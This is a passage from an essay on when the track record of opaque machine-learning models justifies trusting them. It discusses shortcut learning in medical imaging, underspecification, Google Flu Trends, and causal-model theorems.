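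A more serious objection is that the drug analogy leaves out how doctors know that the drugs work. In a randomised trial, chance decides who takes the drug, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. If the treated group does much better, the drug probably caused the improvement. Doctors who don't know how lithium works still know what tends to happen if they prescribe it. A held-back test doesn't show what tends to happen if they act on a model's outputs, because it only compares those outputs with outcomes that nobody changed.

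Doctors used high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants to treat advanced breast cancer, a mistake London blames on their faith in a plausible theory. But the early results also looked good, partly because hospitals had selected patients fit enough to withstand the treatment. Randomised trials later showed that both the theory and the early results were misleading.

London can reply that many medical models only diagnose. A model that finds diabetic eye disease in a photograph of the retina does not predict what a treatment would do. The patient either has the disease or doesn't before anyone runs the model, so the fair comparison is with a blood test, which doctors judge largely by how often it is right. Besides a test on held-back data, London wants hospitals to use each model only for tasks on which researchers have validated it, and to first compare it with standard care in trials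 that measure patients' outcomes. These conditions make the analogy much stronger, but most of the justification then comes from the trials rather than the accuracy figure.

Even a justified belief in a model's result does not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately as a precaution, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups may believe the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a justified belief in the result is necessary for acting on it, but not sufficient. They are right that it isn't sufficient, but it isn't always necessary, since Bank X's analysts could sensibly open a file without believing the alert.

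### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main test case is a model that has an impressive score but that Durán thinks nobody should believe. It comes from Wu and Zhang's *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), which contains their original study and a later defence of it. They collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom had been convicted or were wanted by the police, and trained four kinds of program to tell the 730 from the rest. The best, a neural network, classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly.

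The network had an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.954, which Durán reports as being right about 95% of the time. But AUC is different from accuracy. It is the chance that a randomly chosen criminal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal, so it measures how well the network ranks people. Accuracy also depends on the cutoff score for calling someone a criminal and on the proportion of criminals in the sample. A program that called every man in this collection a non-criminal would have an AUC of 0.5 but an accuracy of 61%.

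Wu and Zhang make a similar mistake in their defence when they calculate what a positive result would mean for an ordinary man. They assume that 0.36% of people are criminals and that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else, so the chance that a flagged man is a criminal is 4.39%. But 89% is roughly the network's overall accuracy. If it wrongly flags 7% of the non-criminals in their sample, it must correctly flag only about 84% of the criminals to have that accuracy, and the chance falls to about 4.2%. The correction doesn't change their conclusion, since nearly all the flagged men would be innocent either way, and they oppose any practical use of the network.

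Even 4% is too high if the network detects something other than criminality. The criminals' photographs came from the police, while a program collected the others from the internet, mostly from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agencies. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that any consistent difference between the two sources matches the labels perfectly, and that the network will use it. Testing on held-back photographs can't reveal this problem because they come from the same two sources.

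Wu and Zhang tried to rule out such artefacts. They assigned the labels at random, retrained the programs and got an accuracy of 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. But even a badly overfitted program can't predict random labels on photographs it hasn't seen, so the result would have been much the same with or without overfitting. Random labels also no longer match the source of the photograph, so the test can't show whether the original programs relied on differences between sources. Wu and Zhang then added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, and the network's accuracy fell to 77% at the highest noise level.

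Wu and Zhang's best evidence is that programs using only the positions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth, were correct about 80% of the time. These positions reveal little about the camera, but they change with a person's expression. Some critics thought that the non-criminals were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile and only found those faces "somewhat more relaxed". This does little to answer the critics, since people may well look more relaxed when they pose for their employer's website.

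Bowyer and colleagues found a similar flaw in another study, which reported 97% accuracy. All its "criminal" images were printed police photographs digitised with one model of camera, and all the others were photographs of live people taken with various cameras. They also doubt that a face could show whether someone is a criminal. If a man plans a crime, commits it, goes to prison and is later released, it is unclear which photographs of him should count as a criminal's.

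### Does theory come back in?

Durán rejects the face classifier for a different reason, based on three types of reliability indicator. Technical performance includes accuracy, good data handling and tests on unfamiliar data. Scientific practice concerns whether the algorithm uses expert knowledge and established concepts, theories and causal structures. The social construction of reliability is the process of debate, testing and replication through which a community accepts or rejects an algorithm's results. In Durán's view, the classifier performs well technically but has no connection with what researchers know about crime, so it is "just a bunch of data analysis".

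Durán contrasts it with BenevolentAI, a system researchers used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system drew on known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, which suggested that baricitinib would make it harder for the virus to enter cells and reduce inflammation. Other researchers then warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses, and the debate helped establish which patients should not take it.

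Durán rejects a seemingly accurate model because it lacks a theory, but reliability may still be enough, since a reliabilist can use theory as evidence about reliability. Given what is known about crime, a face is so unlikely to reveal a conviction that a high score more probably comes from a faulty test. Better tests could overcome this doubt. We would have much more reason to believe the classifier if it did equally well on photographs that one agency had taken of everybody in the same way.

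Durán seems to hold that reliability alone does not justify belief and that a connection with theory is also required. According to the chapter, Wu and Zhang have no justification for calling someone a criminal on the basis of facial traits, however accurate their algorithm is. But this example does not support Durán's view, because one can reject the face classifier without any theory of crime, just by asking where the photographs came from. Durán also softens the requirement by allowing researchers to justify the output of pure data analysis afterwards, for example through clinical trials.

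The chapter says it has no rule for weighing the indicators when they conflict. This is a gap because users most need help when a model performs well but makes no scientific sense. Acceptance by a community can't settle the matter on its own, since surgeons accepted the mistaken theory behind radical breast surgery for decades.

### Which cases count

A model can be reliable for one group of patients and unreliable for another. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that comparing a model with doctors across the whole population, in one community, or among patients with a particular disease can give different results. Suppose a model is correct for 92% of 1,000 patients and a doctor for 90%, but among the 100 who also have kidney disease, the model is correct for 60% and the doctor for 80%.

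For a kidney patient, the narrower record seems more relevant. A record for kidney patients over 80 might be more relevant still, and adding more details would eventually narrow the group to this patient alone. Long before that, there would be too few cases to estimate the model's accuracy well. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 cases give a margin of error of about ±14 points, and 20 cases give ±30. Statisticians call the choice of group the reference-class problem. Goldman's theory has a similar difficulty, because a belief about a bird seen at dusk can be classed as coming from sight, which is generally reliable, or from sight in poor light, which isn't.

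Defenders of reliability can fairly reply that everyone who learns from past cases, including doctors, has this problem. They can also measure a model's error rate among kidney patients. But someone first has to suspect that kidney disease matters, and a search through thousands of possible groups will turn up many differences by chance. Knowing something about the disease helps narrow the search.

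Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, citing Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. Durán credits it with success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' judgement. The mismatch alone does not show whether the system or the doctors were wrong.

A model's record is least helpful in unusual cases. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who consults a model about a patient's perplexing illness. The model may have scored 95% on a medical benchmark, but it could have done so by relying on superficial cues that won't help here. The doctor would like to know how it did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what the doctor is trying to find out.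 Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor needs to know something about the model's internal process.

Critics are right that a model's record gives a doctor little reason to believe its diagnosis of a puzzling case, but the doctor may not need to believe the diagnosis to act on it. If the model suggests a rare disease that a blood test can confirm, even a mediocre record may justify ordering the test. Researchers can also test models on past cases that puzzled specialists, although the next case may be puzzling in a different way. The critics' objection is much stronger when no one can check the answer in time, or when the only way to check it is risky surgery.

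### When the user disagrees

When a model's output contradicts a doctor's existing opinion, the question of how to weigh the two is known as the reconciliation problem. An obvious reliabilist answer is to follow whichever is more reliable. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with the systems'. Hatherley objects that it is often unclear which of the two is more reliable, and that studies claiming to show a model's superiority have usually turned out to be exaggerated or misleading. The second objection may soon be outdated as models improve, but the first partly reflects the reference-class problem, which better models don't remove.

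Even when it is clear that the model is more reliable, its overall record overstates how likely it is to be right in a disagreement. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a doctor does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

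Following the model is still better, but it will be wrong in almost a third of these cases. In practice the errors won't be independent, so a hospital would do better to keep a separate record of past disagreements and which side was right.

Following the model every time would also waste what the doctor knows about the patient. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. A doctor can ask a colleague whether they considered such a fact. With an opaque model, the doctor can be sure the prediction didn't reflect the fact only if nothing in the model's data could have revealed it. If the fact was in the data, the doctor may be unable to tell whether the model used it properly. Still, this is a weaker argument for overruling models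 than it seems, because people tend to see such exceptions too often. Psychologists have often found that people who are free to override a statistical formula do worse than the formula alone.

Updates make the comparison harder. Developers retrain models to keep up with changing conditions. But Hatherley points out that new training data can make a model less accurate, and that even the order of the data can change the result. A doctor might enter the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. Two hospitals that update their copies separately might get different diagnoses for the same patient. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a model.

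Retesting each version solves part of the problem, but a higher score can hide new errors. If an update raises accuracy from 92% to 94%, the new version could still get up to 6% of all cases wrong that the old one got right. Doctors who had learnt when to rely on the old version would not expect these errors. Hatherley cites research in which the joint performance of people and models fell sharply after an update and recovered only once the users had adjusted. Developers can try to avoid such errors and can report which kinds of case have changed, but one version's record is still only indirect evidence about the next.

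### An opaque step in black hole imaging

An opaque model is easier to trust when scientists understand the work around it and can check its results in other ways. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world into a virtual telescope about as wide as the Earth. It samples so little of the incoming signal that many different images would fit the data. The analysis is also slow. The 2019 picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used observations from 2017. Neural networks could speed this up, but nobody could fully understand how they worked.

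*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) argues that astronomers can trust black-box methods without making them interpretable. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and astronomers should track any bias their choices introduce. They should also test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means. In a new domain, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

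One successful example is a search for asteroids in images from the Hubble telescope. Volunteers identified 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a classifier. The classifier then found 2,487 more, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. Almost a third of its finds went unconfirmed, but this did little damage because experts could examine each one. The classifier's opacity was harmless here largely for the same reason.

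Doboszewski and Elder are more worried about PRIMO, although its algorithm is less opaque than a neural network. PRIMO is a method that produced a picture of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp. It learnt from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and uses them to fill in detail too fine for the telescope to resolve, so the observations can't show whether this detail is right. PRIMO also builds on earlier results from the same data, so its agreement with them is not independent support.

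The argument that people can probably establish the reliability of opaque methods in many everyday fields, if astronomers can do so in one as difficult as theirs, is too optimistic about profiling. Black holes are far away and hard to observe, but astronomers have well-tested physics and several methods of making an image from the same data. Bank X had neither a good theory of money laundering nor a second way to find out which customers were guilty.

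Even in physics, a model's good record may apply to fewer cases than it appears to. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model trained on simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains. Given the properties of a single galaxy, it was accurate to within about 10%. But a model trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. Because the model was opaque, the researchers could not easily tell what it had learnt from the first set that did not hold in the second.

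## How reliable patterns fail when conditions change, and what causal knowledge adds

Suppose half the patients in a hospital have a lung infection, and the hospital trains two models to detect it from X-rays. One model relies on a cloudy patch in the lungs, which agrees with the true diagnosis 80% of the time. The other relies on a small mark that a portable scanner prints in the corner of the image. The mark agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time because the infection spreads mostly in intensive care, where staff happen to use the portable scanner. On 10,000 held-back X-rays, the second model is much more accurate, and Hoeffding's inequality puts its true accuracy within about 1.4 points of 95%.

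A second hospital then buys both models. It uses portable scanners equally on every ward, so the mark is unrelated to infection there. The model that relies on the mark drops to 50%, no better than a coin toss, while the one that relies on cloudy patches stays at 80%. The margin of error was correct only for X-rays from the first hospital.

Giving one model both clues would not have helped. When the patch and the mark disagree in the first hospital, and their errors are independent, the chance that the mark is right is

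$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 0.83$$

The most accurate yes-or-no rule therefore always follows the mark and ignores the patch. More X-rays from the same hospital would only confirm this rule.

Machine-learning researchers call the mark a shortcut because it predicts the outcome in the training data but not in the conditions where people want to use the model. They call the difference between the two hospitals a distribution shift. The shortcut exists because of confounding. The ward influences both whether a patient catches the infection and which scanner the staff use, so the infection and the mark occur together although neither causes the other.

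### What a causal account adds

Someone who knows how the first hospital works can split the probability of any combination of facts about a patient into separate mechanisms:

$$P(\text{ward}) \times P(\text{infection} \mid \text{ward}) \times P(\text{patch} \mid \text{infection}) \times P(\text{mark} \mid \text{ward})$$

How often an infection clouds the lungs depends on biology, while how often a ward's X-rays carry the mark depends on which equipment the hospital bought. Different equipment changes only how often the mark appears, so infection is still linked to the cloudy patch but no longer to the mark.

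Statisticians call setting a variable from outside, instead of observing it, an intervention, and write it do(X = x). In the first hospital, 95% of patients with a marked X-ray are infected. If a technician stamped the mark on everybody's X-ray, only 50% of patients with a marked X-ray would be infected, because stamping an image doesn't change who is infected. So P(infection | mark) is 95% and P(infection | do(mark)) is 50%. The hospital's records contain both numbers, but telling which one applies to stamping requires knowing where the mark comes from.

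Causal relations tend to survive when conditions change, but not always. The link between infection and patch would break if a drug cleared the lungs before it cured the infection, or if a new strain left no patch. Even when the link holds, most alarms will be false in a hospital where the infection is rare, as they were when the police screened travellers.

Conversely, a correlation without a causal link can last for decades if nobody disturbs what produces it. The mark will remain an excellent clue in the first hospital until someone moves the scanners. Causal knowledge helps here mainly by showing in advance which changes matter. A doctor who knows why the mark predicts infection will stop trusting the model on the day the new scanners arrive, while one who knows only the 95% figure will find out from the model's mistakes. Bank X, like the second doctor, had no way to know whether its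 link between laundering and loans would vanish if the marketing department redrew its customer groups.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, the year of Anderson's essay, Google began to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. It wanted to anticipate the figures of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which take a week or two to collect from doctors and laboratories. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms that fitted best. Comparing so many terms produces accidental matches, and the engineers had to throw out some about high-school basketball.

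Google Flu Trends became a favourite example of what big data could do. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) investigated what had gone wrong. In a summary of the work, Lazer wrote that the system's estimate was 130% too high at that winter's peak and that its estimates had been much too high for three years.

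Lazer and colleagues blamed "big data hubris", the assumption that large amounts of data can replace traditional data collection instead of adding to it. They also blamed Google's repeated changes to its search engine. Google had started suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough, which probably led more of them to search for flu whether or not they had it. Having flu does make people search for it, so the link was not pure coincidence, as it was with basketball. But its strength depended on the design of the search page, much as the link between infection and mark depended on the hospital's equipment.

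Google could have avoided much of the error without understanding any of this. The CDC kept publishing its figures, so the engineers could have compared each estimate with the official number a few weeks later and corrected the next one. Lazer and colleagues wrote that with this information the system "could have largely healed itself". Even the CDC's figures from three weeks earlier predicted current flu levels better than Google's estimates did, and combining the two worked better still.

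This is a good argument against demanding a causal explanation in every case. When users quickly learn the true outcome from an independent source, they can notice that a correlation is failing and adjust, whatever the reason for the failure. Weather forecasters can do this every day, but Bank X received too little feedback from the authorities to do so. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) also made clear in *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, that they did not think such failures were inherent to big data.

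Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015. By the mid-2020s, flu forecasting in the United States had changed greatly. In the CDC's FluSight project, many research teams submit weekly forecasts of hospital admissions, and the CDC combines them and scores them against actual admissions. The forecasts may use internet data, but nobody relies on it alone.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

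The scanner mark example simplifies a real case, reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on held-back X-rays from those two sources and on the X-rays from Indiana. They measured its performance by AUC, which shows how well the network ranks X-rays with pneumonia above those without.

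| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The middle rows suggest that the network was never very good at telling which patients within one hospital had pneumonia, even before its AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at a third hospital. It did well on the pooled X-rays because 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have had an AUC of 0.861. The score of 0.931 therefore mostly measured the difference between those two hospitals, which didn't help the network detect pneumonia at the third.

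Zech and colleagues checked that a network could recognise the hospital by training one to do only that. It correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient. But the network could still have identified the hospital without the token, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

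The most convincing part of the study is an experiment that varied only the share of pneumonia cases at each hospital. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on held-back X-rays and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.899 on held-back X-rays and 0.641 in Indiana. Making the hospital a better predictor of pneumonia greatly improved the network's performance on held-back X-rays but not in Indiana. It may have made performance in Indiana worse, but that is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

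A model trained and used at only one hospital can have the same problem. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different manufacturers, which a network could tell apart perfectly, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A model trained there could therefore rely on the type of scanner to predict pneumonia, and it would start making new mistakes when the hospital replaced a scanner.

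A shortcut can hold almost everywhere and still be useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It may do well in every hospital that tests it. But the patients who most need a diagnosis have not been treated yet, so they have no tube for the model to detect.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams made the problem worse by taking X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. The classifier of "criminal" faces had the same flaw. Joseph Janizek, who helped investigate the COVID-19 models, told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that such data let a system "learn to recognize datasets" without learning anything about the disease.

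DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model. Their dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from websites and the figures of scientific papers, with more than 112,000 other X-rays from the NIH. The model did very well on X-rays held back from this dataset but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A model trained on the Spanish X-rays, which all came from one research team, had a similar loss when tested on the first dataset. Simpler models generalised no better.

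DeGrave and colleagues then tested what the model was using. X-rays carry small markers that show which side of the patient is which, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. When the researchers moved a marker from an infected patient's X-ray onto a healthy patient's, the model gave the healthy patient higher odds of COVID-19. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Because this intervention changed nothing else about the X-ray, it is better evidence that the model used the markers than a correlation between markers and predictions would be.

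Testing a model on another hospital's patients catches many of these failures, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss shortcuts that both hospitals share. For example, their models could identify a patient's sex in both sets of X-rays. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, part of a model's success at the second hospital would come from recognising men.

Researchers now know to look for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes programs that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as differences in image sharpness. If a program can separate the infected patients from the rest using only sharpness, the dataset has that shortcut. The programs found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists compiled, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals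 had curated. However, they can't detect a kind of shortcut that nobody has thought of.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason that no clinically viable X-ray models emerged in the first year of the pandemic. It says that adding data does not necessarily help, and offers software that checks large collections of X-rays and flags suspicious ones for a person to review. Adding data and screening it both depend on somebody knowing which differences between X-rays are unrelated to disease. This is causal knowledge, though of a modest kind that any radiologist has.

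### Equally accurate models that diverge

According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the COVID-19 researchers made hundreds of models for their audit because randomness in training means that one set of instructions can produce many different models. This variation causes a further problem, even when the training data contain no shortcut that predicts better than the genuine sign.

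In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The procedure then produces one of them more or less arbitrarily. In the hospital with the scanner mark, every well-trained model would have the same fault, since the mark was the better clue. With underspecification, one model may work well in the next hospital while another fails, and testing on the held-out data can't show which is which.

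Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. With $I$ people infected and $S$ still susceptible in a population of $N$, the number infected changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \left(\beta \frac{S}{N} - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

where $\beta$ is how fast an infected person infects others and $D$ is how many days they stay infectious. Early on, almost everybody is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. The early data reveal only this difference. It is 0.2 a day if $\beta$ is 0.3 and $D$ is 10, and also if $\beta$ is 0.7 and $D$ is 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well. Yet at the peak, about 30% of the population would be infected at once in the first version and under 5% in the second.

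The form of this model is exactly right, because D'Amour and colleagues generated the data from it. Even so, they got forecasts with peaks orders of magnitude apart just by changing the computer's initial guess for $D$. In a real epidemic, forecasters also have patient studies that show how long people stay infectious and surveys that show how many others they meet. With this causal knowledge, they can choose one model from several that fit the data equally well, without losing accuracy.

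They found the same problem in much larger models. They trained 50 neural networks to classify photographs. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the networks were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 percentage points. A network's rank on the ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of how it would do on the pixelated ones.

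Some of the other examples are closer to ordinary use than the artificial test with pixelated photographs. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease did about equally well overall, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Other models, trained to judge the similarity of two sentences, differed in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. Two of them were about equally good at the task, but the associations followed American employment statistics closely in one and only weakly in the other.

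This happens even with transparent models. One of the examples is a set of 1,000 linear models, as transparent as Bank X's risk score, that predict pressure in the eye from a person's genes. The models differed in which genetic variant they used from each group of nearly interchangeable ones. All did about equally well on British people, but a model's performance on them was only weakly correlated with its performance on people from other backgrounds (the rank correlation was 0.135).

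Underspecification makes a model's record a weaker reason to trust it, but only when the model is used outside the conditions in which it was tested. A good record on one type of camera is still good evidence of how the model will perform on that camera, but poor evidence of how it will perform on another. Even if a second model, trained by the same team in the same way, succeeds on the new camera, the first may not. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing each model under the particular changes that its users expect. This works if the users can list those changes, which again requires them to know something about how the data arise.

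### What a robust agent must have learnt

Causal knowledge clearly helps people choose models that will cope with change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that the models themselves, including neural networks, must contain something like an account of causes to cope with a wide enough range of new conditions, rather than relying only on other regularities.

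They consider an agent, meaning anything that makes decisions to achieve a goal, such as a program that diagnoses patients. A utility function scores each decision given the facts. The agent's regret is how much worse its decisions score on average than the best possible ones, and it satisfies a regret bound $\delta$ if

$$E[U \mid \text{agent's decisions}] \ge E[U \mid \text{best decisions}] - \delta$$

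The agent must satisfy this bound in the original environment and after any of a large set of changes called local interventions. A local intervention fixes a variable at some value or alters it by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as adding 2 to it. The set also includes random mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability $q$ and another otherwise. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

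A simulated hospital shows how someone could recover causal facts from such an agent. A program has to bet on whether a patient has a cloudy patch in the lungs, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It never sees the patient and knows only how an experimenter has changed the simulation. If the experimenter infects everybody, 80% of patients develop a patch, so the best bet is yes. If the experimenter clears everybody's lungs, the best bet is no. Now suppose the experimenter infects the patients with probability $q$ and clears their lungs otherwise. Betting yes wins with probability $0.8q$ and betting no wins with probability $1 - 0.8q$. The bets are equally good when

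$$q = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.8} = 0.625$$

An ideal program therefore switches from no to yes at 0.625. An observer who doesn't know the 80% figure can try many values of $q$, note where the bet changes, and calculate the figure as $1/(2 \times 0.625)$. Similar bets on uninfected patients show that 20% of them have a patch. The observer has learnt from the program's yes-or-no bets alone that infection causes patches, and how often. If the experimenter instead stamps the scanner mark on every X-ray or removes it from all of them, the program's bets stay the same, so the mark does not cause patches.

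Richens and Everitt's first theorem extends this method to almost any environment in which the best decision depends on the facts. An observer who knows the utility function and sees what an optimal agent chooses under all these interventions can recover every causal link and probability among the variables that affect the utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much an outcome varies but never its average.

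Real agents make mistakes, so the second theorem allows for some regret. With a regret bound of 0.1, the program in the example might switch anywhere between 0.5625 and 0.6875, and the observer could conclude only that infection causes a patch in 73% to 89% of patients. With a bound of 0.01, the range would be 79% to 81%. When the regret is small, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to it, but the observer may still miss weak causal links because of this error.

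The converse, their third theorem, is that someone who has the correct causal model can work out what to do after any of these changes. To do so, they replace the factor that the intervention altered, keep the others, recalculate the expected score of each decision and choose the decision with the highest score. For the second hospital, they replace the probability of a mark on each ward and find that the mark is now worthless. Slight errors in the model's probabilities cause only slight errors in the expected scores, so the regret stays small. Being robust to this set of changes and having a causal model are therefore equivalent, at least in the information they require.

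The result applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every variable that affects their utility, including some they can't observe. No one has shown that a medical model can do this, and the X-ray models failed after a single change. The theorems also assume that the agent's decisions don't affect the variables that determine its utility, which is true of diagnosing patients but not of treating them. Richens and Everitt expect that they can drop this assumption.

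More importantly, a model can work well in one fixed setting without any causal knowledge. In the first hospital, the model that relies on the scanner mark has the lowest regret possible for a yes-or-no rule, but it contains nothing about what causes infection. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may have learnt only a few causal facts.

"Learnt a causal model" here means only that the agent's choices contain the same information as a causal model. A table listing the right decision for every possible change would qualify, although we wouldn't say that it reasons about causes. The theorems therefore don't show how an agent stores what it knows, or that anyone could find that knowledge by looking inside the agent.

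Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any learning algorithm guaranteed to work in new environments must encode causal structure. The proof rests on the worst case, in which a model that uses a feature whose link with the outcome differs between environments will do badly in some environment. This is true, but a hospital may never encounter that environment. Fokoué also treats any feature with an unchanging link to the outcome as causal. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray doesn't cause an infection, yet its link with infection may hold in every hospital that will ever use the model. Fokoué is right that nobody can guarantee success under arbitrary change without causal assumptions, but many useful models need to work under only a few changes.

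### Predicting orbits with and without forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. This allowed very accurate predictions, but he could not explain why the orbits have that shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

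Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly in solar systems it hadn't seen, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. A network that already relied on Newton's law should have needed few examples to learn this, since the force follows directly from the masses and the distance.

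To see what law the predictions implied, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, gravitational force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Three of the five did not include distance.

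The researchers compared the network with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from that model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the force depends on a planet's mass, and the positions contain very little information about it. A light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same path around a sun. But the missing information about mass can't explain why the formulas recovered from the network differ between samples or leave out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

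The result is harder to interpret as evidence of how the network predicts orbits, because the nonsensical formulas describe its outputs on a new task after extra training. It may have predicted positions by a sensible method that doesn't involve forces. Results from the board game Othello suggest how this can happen. Networks trained to predict legal moves learnt as much about the board as that task required. When used to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong one that allowed the same legal next moves as the real one.

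In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that fairly small changes to the design of the network make a large difference. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as separate symbols. The network began with no information that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501, and it never fully learnt a map of the space, so it could hardly work out distances. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added random noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up into large ones.

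The new network predicted well but still did not use Newton's method. Its input included up to 100 past positions, and its internal values closely tracked the length and width of the ellipse, as if it fitted a curve to the whole path and continued it. Liu and colleagues then limited the input to the two latest positions. These are enough in Newtonian physics because they give the current position and velocity, which determine what happens next. With this limit, the internal values tracked the gravitational force almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 compared with 0.9 before, and tracked the shape of the ellipse less well.

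The network that saw 100 positions, which fits ellipses, still made the better forecasts, because errors in single positions matter less when it can use the whole path. Anyone who compared the two networks on held-back orbits would pick this one, and for undisturbed orbits they would be right. But suppose a sun suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit would then be moving just fast enough to escape, and would leave on a parabola. A forecaster who continued the old circle would be wrong immediately, while one who knew Newton's law would need only the new mass to correct the forecast. Liu and colleagues expect networks that learn the mechanism to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

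They also point out that their method works only if the researcher already knows what to look for. They measured how closely the network's internal values tracked the force because Newton had shown that force matters. The network itself was trained only to predict positions. If they had trained it on a system whose laws nobody knows, it might have contained an equally good quantity that no one would have thought to check.

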